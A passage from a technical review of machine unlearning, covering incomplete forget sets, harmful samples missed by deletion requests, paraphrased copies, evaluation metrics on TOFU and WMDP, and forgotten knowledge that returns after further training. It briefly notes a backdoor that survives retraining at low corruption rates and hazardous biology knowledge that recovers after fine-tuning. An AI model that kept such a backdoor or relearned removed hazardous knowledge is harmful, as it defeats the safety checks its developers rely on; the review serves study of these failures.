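They also built the adjacent set automatically. For each forget-set image, they found the 20 retained images with the closest features, then took the 10% of retained images that appeared most often in these lists. This worked about as well as using the superclasses. But it would also tend to collect target images missing from the forget set, because their features are often similar too. TARF drops the retained data that reacts most like the forget set, while this method restores the retained data that most resembles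 it, so on the same incomplete request the two could treat many of the same images in opposite ways.

### Choosing weights that matter less to the retained data

Another way to protect neighbours is to change fewer of the weights they depend on. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, start from an existing method that resets the weights most important to the forget set and then retrains only those weights on the retained data. They score a weight θⱼ by |θⱼ · gⱼ|, where gⱼ is the slope of the loss for that weight. In their most successful version, they compute one score on the forget set, sⱼ^F, and another on the retained set, sⱼ^R, and rank the weights by

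max(sⱼ^F − sⱼ^R, 0)

A weight that matters more to the retained data gets a score of zero. The method groups the scores by neuron and resets the highest-ranked neurons until it has covered 30% of the network's weights.

A "retain-similar" set measures the damage unlearning does to retained images that resemble the forget set. For each of 5,000 randomly chosen forget-set images in CIFAR-10, it includes the retained image of the same class with the most similar features, which gives 4,575 images after removing duplicates. On this set, the original method scored 0.31 points below a retrained model, and the new method scored 0.04 points below. On ordinary test images, the shortfall fell from 2.58 points to 0.64.

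The test set is useful because it checks the retained samples most likely to suffer. The evidence for the method is weaker. A difference of 0.31 points is about 14 images and one of 0.04 is about two, and four of the ten new variants did worse than the original on this measure. The original method also did less damage to the similar images than to the retained set as a whole. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that images with many close neighbours are easier to relearn. A random forget set leaves most of each class in training, so protecting similar images is much easier in this case than keeping babies while forgetting boys.

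False-retain data would affect both stages of this method. It would raise sⱼ^R for the weights that store the harmful pattern, making them less likely to be reset, and the model would then be retrained on it. A few missed samples might hardly change the scores, but the retraining would still include them. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues didn't test this case.

### Concepts that appear together

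In image generators, unlearning can damage a legitimate concept that appears in the same pictures as the target, even if the two don't look alike. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Occurring Associated REtained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, give the example of nudity. Every nude image shows a person, so unlearning nudity can stop the model from generating people at all.

Kim and colleagues call harmless concepts that co-occur with the target CARE, short for the title of their paper. They introduce a CARE score that measures how well generated images preserve these concepts, and report that it correlates strongly with human annotations. Their method, ReCARE, extracts words for these concepts from the target images and uses them in training to protect the concepts. In tests on nudity, Van Gogh's style and the tench, ReCARE achieved the best overall balance between removing the target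 and preserving the rest.

The word list has the same weakness as an adjacent set. When the target is nudity, the list should include "person" but not a word for a particular kind of nude image, although both describe the same pictures. Co-occurrence alone can't distinguish them, so the selection also has to consider what the words mean. If a harmful word ended up on the list, the training would presumably protect part of the target.

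Erasing a concept can affect legitimate concepts more than variants of the target. *CRCE* (2025) gives an example in which erasing "cat" from an image generator damages "dog" while "Siamese cat" survives, so no threshold on how strongly a concept reacts could sort the two correctly. The paper proposes asking a language model for knowledge that the image generator's reaction doesn't provide. The language model lists other expressions for the target and related concepts to keep, and both lists are used during erasure.

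### What the developer has to supply

A written definition can provide the missing information about where the target ends. For example, "any image of a human being" includes babies, while "boys and girls, but not infants or adults" excludes them. Someone still has to apply the definition to the data, and some cases will be unclear, such as teenagers if the target is "children".

A few labelled boundary cases may be enough when the data falls into clear groups. A request that names boys and girls could mean "boys and girls", "children" or "people". Labelling one baby image as harmful or harmless shows whether the request extends beyond boys and girls, and labelling one image of a man shows whether it includes adults. If one of these three readings is correct, the two labels determine what should happen to all 1,500 images of babies, men and women.

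Labeling is most useful for retained samples that are close to the forget set or react strongly to a short gradient ascent, because removal and protection are most likely to conflict there. A developer could add the harmful ones to the forget set or drop them from training, and put the legitimate ones in the adjacent set. Labeling a separate sample of the remaining data would help catch cases like "Siamese cat", which belong to the target but barely react to the ascent.

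Checking for scattered corruption takes far more labels, because a developer can infer little about one sample from another. If a developer checks 20 random images from a group and finds them all clean, up to about 14% of the group could still be corrupted, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of 0.2%, at which Goel and colleagues' backdoor still survived retraining, the developer would need to check about 1,500 random images and find them all clean.

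## Similar samples, copies and the test of success

Whether "children" includes teenagers is a matter of judgment, but most people would expect a reworded copy of a deleted document to be deleted too. If the forget set misses the copy, a developer who retrains on everything outside that set will still train on it, which is the correct outcome under the usual definition of unlearning.

In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) think this practice is based on a misreading of the definition of unlearning. In their view, unlearning a sample means removing all its influence, including the influence it shares with similar samples. They hid copies of the deleted samples in the training data to find out how much of that influence remains after unlearning.

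### Masked images and paraphrased questions

Xu and colleagues built three sets of 500 images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. Each set contains three target images, five altered copies of each target and 482 other images. They made each copy by dividing the target into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels and blacking out a random 30% of the blocks for MNIST, 10% for Fashion-MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10. If a target and its copies should all be removed, a request that lists only the target has an identified fraction of one sixth.

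These samples are damaged copies, so they are easier to match than different pictures of the same thing. Xu and colleagues stress that the MNIST copies differ considerably, with a cosine similarity mostly below 0.8, but masking alone would produce similarities that low. Two copies that each keep a random 70% of an image share about 49% of it, which gives a cosine of roughly 0.49/0.7 = 0.7.

For text, they took 50 question-and-answer pairs from PKU-Alignment, a safety data set that includes harmful requests. They had a language model rephrase each pair 100 times and kept 50 usable versions of each. Adding 2,450 other pairs brought the training set to 5,000, half of them paraphrases. Each target is one of 51 versions of the same pair, so an unlearning request that lists only the target has an identified fraction of about 2%.

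To test an image model, Xu and colleagues reconstructed training images from its weights, then measured how closely the best reconstruction matched the target. To test a language model, they asked it the target's question and compared its answer with the one in the training data using ROUGE, which measures how much the wording of two texts overlaps.

### What remained after unlearning

Retraining worked when the training set contained no copies of the target, and the best reconstruction no longer looked like it. With the five copies present, the best reconstruction still closely resembled the target, even though the new model had never trained on that image. The copies were as easy to reconstruct as before. Fine-tuning the model on a changed label for the target failed in the same way.

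The language experiments covered five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and eight variants of four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. After a model had unlearned one target, its answers to the 50 paraphrased questions usually scored lower than they had just before unlearning, but higher than they had before the model trained on this data. The models almost always scored higher on the target's own question if their training data had included the paraphrases.

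Xu and colleagues didn't retrain the language models because of the cost, so their results don't show whether a method failed to remove the target's own contribution or removed it and left the paraphrases' contribution. In the image experiments, only the second explanation is possible for retraining, because retraining removes the target's own contribution.

Another test left the paraphrases out of the training data. The models were trained on the targets and unlearned them, but again answered the paraphrased questions better than before training. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the failure to remove similar training samples, but the training data in this test contained none. Unlearning more likely suppressed one wording of each answer. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a finding by Li et al. (2025) that gradient ascent and NPO can shift probability from the target answer to other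 answers with the same meaning.

Xu and colleagues also state a theorem about shared influence. They measure a sample's influence by the mutual information I(x; M), which is how much the model M reveals about the sample x. For similar samples x₁ and x₂, the theorem is

I(x₂; M | x₁) < I(x₂; M)

Suppose both samples contain the same random bit and the model reveals it. The right-hand side is then one bit, and the left-hand side is zero, because anyone who has x₁ already knows the bit. Deleting x₁ doesn't stop the model from learning the bit, because x₂ also contains it. The example is sound, but the proof is circular because it assumes that the information shared by the two samples and the model is positive, and that quantity is defined as the right-hand side minus the left.

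### Removing the copies as well

For images, Xu and colleagues propose searching the retained set for the pictures most similar to the target, deleting those too and retraining. They tried deleting three, five, seven and ten similar pictures. The more they deleted, the less the reconstructions resembled the target, and with five deleted they looked clearly different. On Fashion-MNIST, deleting five extra images lowered accuracy by only 0.5% compared with deleting the target alone. However, they had planted five copies themselves, and a real developer wouldn't know how many there were. Their similarity measure compares images pixel by pixel, so it works for masked copies but would probably miss a photograph of the same person from another angle.

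For language models, they add random noise to the internal activations during unlearning:

h̃ = h + γξ

Here h is the activation, ξ is Gaussian noise and γ sets its size. The aim is to spread the forgetting to nearby wordings. Noise alone was unreliable because the result depended too heavily on γ, so they also generated paraphrases of the target and unlearned those. The full loss is

L = α₁ L_target + α₂ L_paraphrases + α₃ L_KL

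The last term penalises changes in the model's output on the remaining data. With this loss, scores on the paraphrased questions fell to about their level before training, and general performance barely changed.

As printed, the first two terms are the ordinary training loss, so minimising them would teach the model the text. Gradient ascent needs the opposite sign. The last term could also keep the model from forgetting the hidden paraphrases if the developer computes it over the whole retained set. The test favoured the method, because the generated and hidden paraphrases were rewordings of the same pairs.

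### A sample or the information in it

Xu and colleagues count retraining as a failure when copies remain, but most researchers use retraining as the standard of success. Georgiev and colleagues explain why with a sentence from the Harry Potter books: "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more." Very similar sentences occur in other novels and in legal cases, so a model that had perfectly unlearned the books might still be able to recite this sentence.

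Experiments show that a model can complete a passage word for word even after exact copies of it are removed from the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected passages that the models could complete word for word. It then removed all training text that shared a run of n words or word fragments with those passages and trained new models from scratch, which could still complete some of the passages. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar result for a model with about 1 billion parameters, after every exact occurrence of 1,000 memorised passages was removed.

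When a person withdraws a record for privacy reasons, the argument for removing only that record's contribution is that the person has no claim on what other people supplied. The company may have the same fact from a public register, and the model will have learned general patterns from thousands of strangers. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that perfect retraining without the record satisfies a formal privacy definition, "deletion-as-control" by Cohen et al., because a company that retrains needs to keep only the remaining data.

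The case for removing the information is that a person who wants their address deleted usually fears that the model will give it to a stranger. It makes no difference to them which page the model learned it from. Copies also defeat any accounting that goes sample by sample. Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorisation score defined by Feldman (2020):

mem(x) = Pr[correct on x | trained on D] − Pr[correct on x | trained on D ∖ {x}]

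If six pages give the address, deleting any one of them hardly changes the model's answer, so all six have a score near zero. A company that considered each page separately could conclude every time that the model needs no change.

Differential privacy has the same limitation. With ε = 0.1, removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. For k records, the standard bound is e^(kε). If a fact appears in 51 versions, as in Xu and colleagues' text data, the bound for removing all of them is e^5.1, or about 164, which guarantees almost nothing.

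For harmful content, the case for the sample-based definition is mainly about honesty. A model may be able to work out a dangerous fact from harmless textbooks, even if no training document states it. Yoon and colleagues agree that preventing unsafe answers is worthwhile, but they don't want anyone to mistake compliance with a policy for equivalence to retraining.

Someone who asks a model for weapon instructions gets the same help whichever document the model learned them from. Deleting one version while keeping 50 paraphrases therefore does almost nothing to prevent this.

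The choice is less clear-cut for privacy and should depend on what the similar sample contains. If a second page gives the same person's address, it contains the information they want removed. A page about their neighbours only makes the address easier to guess, and the person has little claim to have that page forgotten.

### One model, two verdicts

In this invented example, six forum posts contain Ana's phone number and mention her city. She knows about only one of the posts and asks to have it deleted. After unlearning, the developer asks three models 100 differently worded questions about each fact and counts the correct answers.

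| Fact | Unlearned model | Request-only reference | Full-removal reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 90 | 91 | 0 |
| City | 94 | 95 | 30 |

The unlearned model is within one point of the request-only reference on both facts, so it passes that test. It is 90 points away from the full-removal reference on the phone number and 64 points away on the city.

The full-removal reference names the right city 30 times because many other members of the forum live there. A model that never named it would therefore be 30 points from this reference too.

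### Correct answers from a model that never saw them

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of guessing on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. The forget set contained all 400 pairs about 20 of them, and the reference was a "retain model" trained on the other 3,600 pairs. Since the request was complete, this model was both the request-only and the full-removal reference.

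Kim and colleagues asked both the original questions and indirect ones that left out the author's name and other identifying details. They used another language model to judge whether each answer leaked specific information from the forget set.

| Model | Leakage, direct questions | Leakage, indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all pairs | 98.25% | 15.60% |
| Retain model | 23.75% | 3.60% |
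| NPO | 8.50% | 3.15% |
| RMU | 4.00% | 14.55% |
| CURE | 2.25% | 4.80% |

The retain model leaked on 95 of the 400 direct questions, even though it had not trained on any of them. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the similar distributions of the retained and forgotten examples. The retain model had learned patterns in the data set that often held for authors it had not trained on.

Their examples fit this explanation, but some are weak evidence of leakage. The retain model correctly answered that none of an author's books had become films, but that answer is likely to be right for any obscure author. It also answered that a romance writer had tried historical fiction, which is more specific but not rare. A fuller test would ask the model the same questions before any TOFU training. If the model leaked much less then, the retained pairs would be responsible for most of the difference.

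Those pairs are about other authors, so none of them is false-retain data. The correct score for unlearning here is therefore 23.75%, and a method that leaks less overshoots the reference. Kim and colleagues deliberately aim for a lower score. Their method, CURE, leaves the original model's weights unchanged, checks each draft answer against a list of forgotten facts and rewrites it if it leaks. Reducing leakage further is a reasonable goal for a company that wants to keep certain facts out of its product, but it differs from matching either reference.

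### Why output scores can mislead

RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal activations on the forget set, looks successful if the test contains only direct questions, but on indirect questions the resulting model leaks almost as much as the original. NPO reduces both kinds of leakage, but it also lowers the model's score on questions about the retained authors from 0.995 to 0.486.

The wording of the expected answer can matter as much as the wording of the question. TOFU's "forget quality" score is based on a statistical test of whether the unlearned model and the retain model differ in the probability they assign to wrong answers relative to a paraphrase of the right one. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the test's p-value, so the best score is zero.

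In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to unlearn 1% of TOFU. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet in their examples the model still reproduced the answers it was meant to forget word for word. When they computed the score with the original answers instead of paraphrases, it was −31.05. Even −5.03 is a poor score, equivalent to a p-value of about 0.00001, but readers who look only for improvement would miss that.

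Their alternative, FADE, has each model generate answers and checks how likely the other model finds them. For a given question, writing p for the retain model's probabilities and q for the unlearned model's,

FADE = E_p[log(p/q)] + E_q[log(q/p)]

The first average is over answers from the retain model and the second over answers from the unlearned one. The total is zero only if the two models give every answer with the same probability. By this measure, many methods left the model further from the retain model than it had been before unlearning. FADE doesn't depend on a fixed answer, but it still depends on the choice of reference model. If the developer trains the reference model on harmful data that the forget set missed, an unlearned model will get a worse FADE score for having lost that data.

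### Looking inside the model

Since a model can score zero on a class that it still encodes, some researchers test the feature representations directly.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared unlearned models' feature representations with those of ten models retrained without the deleted class. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Put one network's feature vectors for a set of images in the rows of a matrix X, and the other network's in Y. Then

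CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of images, so CKA measures how similarly the two networks arrange the images, with a maximum of 1. Two retrained networks won't match exactly, so Yong and colleagues used the range of CKA values among their ten retrained networks, 0.777 to 0.836 on the deleted class, as the normal range.

To test whether the class was easy to relearn, they then trained each model further on five images of the deleted class and counted the passes until it recognised 90% of test images from that class. The table shows the results for one CIFAR-10 class and a ResNet-18.

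| Model | Accuracy on deleted class | CKA with retrained models | Passes to relearn | Accuracy on other classes by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 0.580 | – | – |
| Retrained | 0.00% | 0.800 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) | 36–58% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 0.00% | 0.603 | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 0.517 | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) | 0% |
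| Amnesiac | 0.00% | 0.087 | Never (0 of 3 runs) | – |

All four unlearning methods look nearly perfect when judged by accuracy, but none comes close to the normal range for CKA. SCRUB moved the representations further from those of the retrained models than the original model's were.

A low CKA doesn't always mean that the model remembers the class. Amnesiac's representations were by far the least like those of a retrained model, yet it didn't relearn the class within the limit. It seems to have scrambled the representations, which is a different failure from leaving them intact. SCRUB's fast recovery is also suspect, because a model with 90% accuracy on one class and 0% on all the others may be giving every input the same label.

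The strongest evidence of surviving knowledge is for Selective Synaptic Dampening and POUR-D, a method designed to change representations. Models unlearned with either method relearned the class sooner than the retrained models and kept more of their accuracy on other classes. The comparison with retrained models is essential because training on five images can teach a model the class from scratch as well as restore what it had learned before.

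These tests need a reference model too. The whole class was deleted here, so there was only one way to retrain. With an incomplete request, a model retrained on data that still included the missed examples would encode the harmful class and relearn it quickly, so an unlearned model that did the same would appear normal.

### Forgotten content that comes back

A model can recover forgotten content when it is trained further on data that doesn't contain that content. Researchers call this benign relearning, and most had attributed it to shared topics, as when text about Harry Potter's world revives text from the Harry Potter books. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found two flaws in the evidence. The data sets closest to the topic were sometimes larger, so the models trained on them for more steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement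 at the end could miss the peak. When the team compared peak recovery over equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless Latin filler revived the forgotten text about as well as text about the books did.

They then used TOFU to separate the effect of topic from that of sentence form. The models had to forget the full names of certain authors. One extra training set contained other questions about the same authors, and a second contained full-name questions about different authors. The second set restored the forgotten names far more often, although it contained none of them and the first set included some in its answers.

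Yoon, Hong and colleagues traced this to the model having mostly lost the ability to begin the answer. As unlearning went on, the model's loss rose faster on the stock phrases in an answer, such as "The full name of the author is", than on the name itself. Training on other full-name questions restored the stock phrases, and the names followed. The gradients were consistent with this explanation. In the unlearned model, the full-name questions had gradients much closer to those of the forgotten examples, so by the first-order rule each training step on them should also lower the loss on the forgotten answers.

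The full-name questions came from TOFU's retained set, so ordinary fine-tuning on retained data could revive forgotten content even if that data contained no harmful samples. Training on false-retain data works differently, because it teaches the harmful content directly. A developer who sees the content return may not be able to tell which of the two caused it. In an experiment, running the same extra training on a full-removal reference would show how much of the recovery was new learning.

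Yoon, Hong and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting the forget-set questions in varied forms before unlearning, much as Xu and colleagues did with their paraphrases. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the varied questions, none of the names came back. The model also forgot in fewer steps and lost less of its other knowledge, with an average score of 0.31 on the retained authors versus 0.16 without rewriting. Rewriting only adds new wordings of facts already in the forget set, so it doesn't help remove facts that the request left out.

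## Language models: facts left out of the request

Rewording a request helps a model forget the facts in it, but the person making the request may leave other facts out. The model could still forget those if forgetting some facts about a person made it forget the rest, much as gradient ascent on images of boys and girls damaged an image classifier's recognition of men. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim and colleagues tested this on TOFU's invented authors and found that the model retained the omitted facts about as well as facts about anyone else.

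### Half the facts about each author

The researchers chose 20 of the 200 authors as targets and used 15 question-and-answer pairs about each. They trained the model on ten of the 15. The request included five of those ten and omitted the other five, which are the false-retain data, so the identified fraction is 50%. The remaining five pairs were kept out of training for another test, in which the request also includes things the model never learned.

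The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, also trained on all 20 pairs about each of the other 180 authors. Kim and colleagues then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent on the requested pairs. The table shows the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, averaged per token (a word or word fragment).

| Request | Steps | Requested facts | Omitted facts | Facts about other authors |
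|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Partial | 12 | 0.921 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Partial | 24 | 0.650 | 0.901 | 0.888 |
| Partial | 60 | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Partial, plus never-learned facts | 60 | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

Unlearning with the partial request lowered the model's probability for the omitted facts by more than a third, but it lowered the probability for facts about the other authors by almost as much. A developer wouldn't release a model that had forgotten so much about everyone, and repairing it would probably restore the omitted facts too.

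### Subtracting the general damage

Kim and colleagues use two measures to separate forgetting from general decline. Write ΔL for the rise in average loss on a group of facts. Then

targeted forgetting effect = ΔL(requested) − ΔL(other authors)

entity generalisation effect = ΔL(omitted) − ΔL(other authors)

By the first-order rule, one step of ascent makes the entity generalisation effect about

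η (g_requested · g_omitted − g_requested · g_other)

where each g is the average gradient on a group. The effect is positive only if the gradient of the requested facts is better aligned with the omitted facts about the same authors than with facts about other authors. When Kim and colleagues recalculated both measures at every step, targeted forgetting rose sharply and entity generalisation stayed near zero.

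As a rough check, the probabilities in the table can be converted to losses per token by taking negative logarithms. These losses rose by about 1.16 on the requested facts, 0.47 on the omitted ones and 0.41 on the other authors. The targeted effect over the whole run is therefore about 0.75 and the generalisation effect about 0.05. With only 100 omitted pairs, a difference that small could easily be chance. The omitted facts count as surviving because their loss rose about as much as the loss on the other authors.

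In the image experiments, by contrast, the missed classes of people lost far more accuracy than unrelated classes. Photographs of boys and men share many visual features, whereas two facts about an author may share little besides a name. Knowing where a writer was born doesn't help a model state their father's occupation. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem with methods that edit facts directly. Separate edits for prompts about the same subject often change the weights in divergent directions.

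### Asking the model to forget what it never learned

A cautious person might list everything about themselves in the request, including details the model never learned, but this can damage the model's knowledge of other people. In the last row of the table, adding the five never-learned pairs per author lowered the probability on other authors from 0.658 to 0.412, while the probability on the requested facts barely changed, from 0.312 to 0.292.

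Each kind of pair made up half of the enlarged forget set, so one step changes the loss on the other authors by about

(η/2) (g_requested · g_other + g_never-learned · g_other)

Kim and colleagues found that the term for the never-learned facts was much larger than the term for the memorised ones. They reason that the never-learned facts have no specific memory to erase, so the gradient overlaps with the model's general knowledge. Gradient size probably matters too. The model already gives memorised answers with almost no error, so their gradients start out small, but it assigns low probability to the never-learned answers, so their gradients start out larger.

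Over-broad unlearning requests are much riskier with gradient ascent than with retraining, because gradient ascent on facts the model doesn't know can damage everything it does know.

### Building the forget set from the model's own answers

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to ask the model what it knows. Their method, CONFS (CONfession-to-Forget-Set), needs only a person's name and has five steps:

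1. Ask the model to recall everything it can about the person. CONFS takes five sampled answers, since a single answer rarely contains everything.
2. Split the answers into triplets of subject, relation and object. For example, "B.S. in Economics from the Wharton School" becomes separate facts about the person's degree, subject and school.
3. Probe again for details. If an object is something with attributes of its own, such as a book, ask the model for one of them, such as the year of publication. Stop if it answers "unknown".
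4. Turn each fact into one or two questions with short answers.
5. Ask the model each question five more times. A second language model estimates how strongly each new answer contradicts the original one, and CONFS discards the question if the average probability of contradiction is 0.7 or more.

The surviving questions and answers form the forget set, which any unlearning method can use. GPT-4o does the splitting and writes the questions, but all the facts come from the model under test. The process takes about four minutes per author. The final check is fairly lenient because an answer passes even if three of the five new samples contradict it.

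Kim and colleagues compared the result with TOFU's original data for 20 authors and with two other forget sets built without that data. One was built by asking a language model to list facts freely, and the other by following the procedure of RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning public figures. Recall is the share of the original facts that a forget set recovers, and precision is the share of the set's questions that match an original fact. The last two columns show answer probabilities after gradient ascent.

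| Forget set | Questions | Recall | Precision | Target authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 400 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 0.303 | 0.331 |
| Free recall | 392 | 17.7% | 9.4% | 0.540 | 0.527 |
| RWKU procedure | 4,000 | 15.8% | 25.8% | 0.385 | 0.368 |
| CONFS | 300 | 37.8% | 43.0% | 0.372 | 0.621 |

Unlearning with CONFS removed knowledge of the target authors nearly as well as unlearning with the original data, and it preserved far more knowledge of the other authors. With NPO, CONFS removed less than the original data did, leaving a probability of 0.443 instead of 0.318, but it again preserved much more. Most of the improvement in precision came from the consistency check. Before the check, the set had 757 questions and a precision of 22.7%.

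Unlearning on the original data lowered the probability on other authors to 0.331. This is puzzling if damage comes from a mismatch between the forget set and what the model memorized, because the original data should then do the least damage. TOFU's questions about different authors are similar in form, so ascent on the originals may have affected other authors through the shared wording, whereas CONFS used newly written questions. The runs may also have differed in length, since a larger forget set takes more steps per pass.

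CONFS is meant to find everything, but its recall was 37.8%, partly because the scoring was strict. If an original answer gave both a city and a country of birth, CONFS received no credit for two questions that covered one each. More than half of the missed items had at least one component in the forget set, so CONFS found some part of at least 69% of the original answers. The facts it missed completely would presumably survive unlearning, because entity generalisation was close to zero with all three substitute forget sets.

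On ten real public figures, CONFS did only slightly better than RWKU's own forget set with gradient ascent and NPO. The gain was clearest when the model was trained to refuse, where overlap with the correct answers was 0.368 with CONFS and 0.525 with RWKU's set. But overlap on related people and topics was also lower with CONFS, at 0.488 compared with 0.529.

CONFS captures whatever the model outputs consistently, whether or not it is true. That suits a privacy request, since a false claim repeated about someone can also harm them. But an answer doesn't show which training document it came from, and attempts to infer this from a large language model do little better than chance. CONFS can therefore improve the forget set without identifying any false-retain documents. If the developer later trains on the retained set, the model can relearn the facts from those documents.

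### Coverage matters more than correctness

Earlier work linked the quality of forgetting to how much of the target the forget set covers. In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked models to write and verify 20 questions and answers about each TOFU author, then compared unlearning on these with unlearning on the 20 original pairs. For NPO combined with training on other data, forget quality (here the p-value itself, so higher is better) was 0.5253 with the original pairs and 0.0875 with the generated ones. Replacing more of the generated pairs with originals, while keeping the total at 20, improved forgetting for most methods. Generating more questions also helped, but the model usually lost more of its other knowledge.

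The MAGE method in *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches the model's memory more systematically. It prompts the model about a person ten times and keeps the names, places and works that recur in at least 20% or 30% of the answers. It then prompts the model about each of these in connection with the person, and builds questions from the resulting network. In a TOFU test with NPO, unlearning with the original data lowered the probability of the target answers from 0.995 to 0.036, compared with 0.073 for MAGE and 0.439 for Ma and colleagues' approach. In one author's profile, MAGE recovered the birth year, awards and books that direct questioning had missed, but missed the parents' jobs, which direct questioning had found.

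Li and colleagues also varied the share of factually correct statements in MAGE's forget sets from 0% to 100%, and the results of gradient ascent hardly changed. The model itself had generated the false statements, so it presumably already assigned them fairly high probability. Kim and colleagues' never-learned facts, by contrast, were true of the invented authors but new to the model. This difference may explain why the two findings seem to conflict. The outcome probably depends on whether the model already tends to give the answer, rather than on whether the answer is correct.

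A forget set that covers more facts about a target doesn't always cause more forgetting. In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025), one version of the method captured nearly 90% of the known facts about a target and another captured substantially fewer, but both reduced accuracy on the target to 0%. The version with more facts preserved more unrelated knowledge, so a method can sometimes make up for missing facts by forgetting less selectively.

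### When a fraction of the data is enough

Other experiments suggest that an incomplete forget set hardly matters. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) masked random tokens in every forget document before unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept documents whole but used only a random few of them. A coreset is a small subset that can replace the full set.

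Both teams used WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. The table shows their biology results with RMU on the same 7-billion-parameter model. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

| Experiment | Forget data | Hazardous biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | None (original model) | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Masking | Complete | 32.3% | 56.9% |
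| Masking | 30% of tokens hidden | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| Coreset | None (original model) | 64.7% | 58.5% |
| Coreset | All documents | 30.5% | 57.5% |
| Coreset | Random 10% of documents | 27.6% | 56.7% |
| Coreset | Random 5% of documents | 28.0% | 56.7% |

Masking noticeably weakened unlearning only above about 30%. The small subsets needed more than the usual single pass over the data, and a 1% subset needed more than 70. Seventy passes over 1% of the documents take about as many steps as 70% of one pass over all of them, so using the 1% subset reduces the number of documents needed more than it reduces computation.

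Both teams attribute the results to the words that remain in the forget set. In one masked passage about vaccines, 89.4% of the terms that a language model had rated as important were still visible. In the masking study, unlearning only the important terms worked about as well as unlearning the full text, and in the coreset study it achieved most of the effect.

### Why a topic behaves differently from a list of facts

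The masking result is the easier one to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' experiment because, as Wang and colleagues point out, missing text within a sample is a different problem from missing samples. Hiding words at random leaves some of every document, and when 30% of the tokens are hidden, a word that appears five times has only a 0.2% chance of disappearing completely. Omitting a question-and-answer pair removes all of it.

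That distinction can't explain the coreset result, where 95% of the documents were missing. Whether the remaining data repeats what is missing probably matters more. Articles on dangerous pathogens share vocabulary and concepts, so a few dozen can cover much of the topic. But an author's birthplace may appear in only one pair, so the other pairs can't replace it. Pal and colleagues suspect that correlations within the benchmarks cause the coreset effect, and expect it to shrink if the forget examples are less closely related.

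*Learning What to Forget* also supports the idea that some examples can stand in for a whole topic. Mohanty, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, study broad targets such as toxic comments. They train a classifier to separate the forget data from the retained data and rank each forget example x by an estimate of

log (p_forget(x) / p_retain(x))

which is high for examples typical of the unwanted data and rare in the rest. Choosing the highest-ranked examples reduced the number needed to reach a fixed level of forgetting. However, they choose from a complete list. A person who has found only some of the harmful data can't choose which examples they found, and the missing ones may all be of one kind.

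Repetition doesn't fully explain why unlearning small random subsets of the Harry Potter books also made models worse at reciting the books as a whole. Most passages were outside the subset, and a particular sentence rarely occurs twice. The models may have lost the ability to continue anything that reads like Harry Potter. After unlearning on WMDP, models answered biology prompts with strings of punctuation and broken words, which suggests similarly broad damage.

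The choice of comparison data could therefore account for part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues subtract the damage to similar questions about other authors from the fall in probability of the omitted facts. If they had compared the omitted facts only with general knowledge, the same fall might have looked like successful generalisation. The coreset experiments check general ability mainly with MMLU, which mostly covers subjects far from the hazardous knowledge. After subtracting the damage to harmless biology articles, less of the effect might count as forgetting that knowledge.

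Neither design tests whether training on false-retain data counteracts unlearning. The main TOFU test used gradient ascent alone, and the retained data in the coreset benchmarks is typically unrelated to the target. The model apparently never trained on the omitted 95% of documents while it was unlearning the other 5%, but a real developer's retained set could contain all of the omitted documents. Pal and colleagues found that some models unlearned with small subsets recovered hazardous biology knowledge faster and more fully after further training on unrelated maths problems, so their forgetting was more fragile even when the initial test scores matched.

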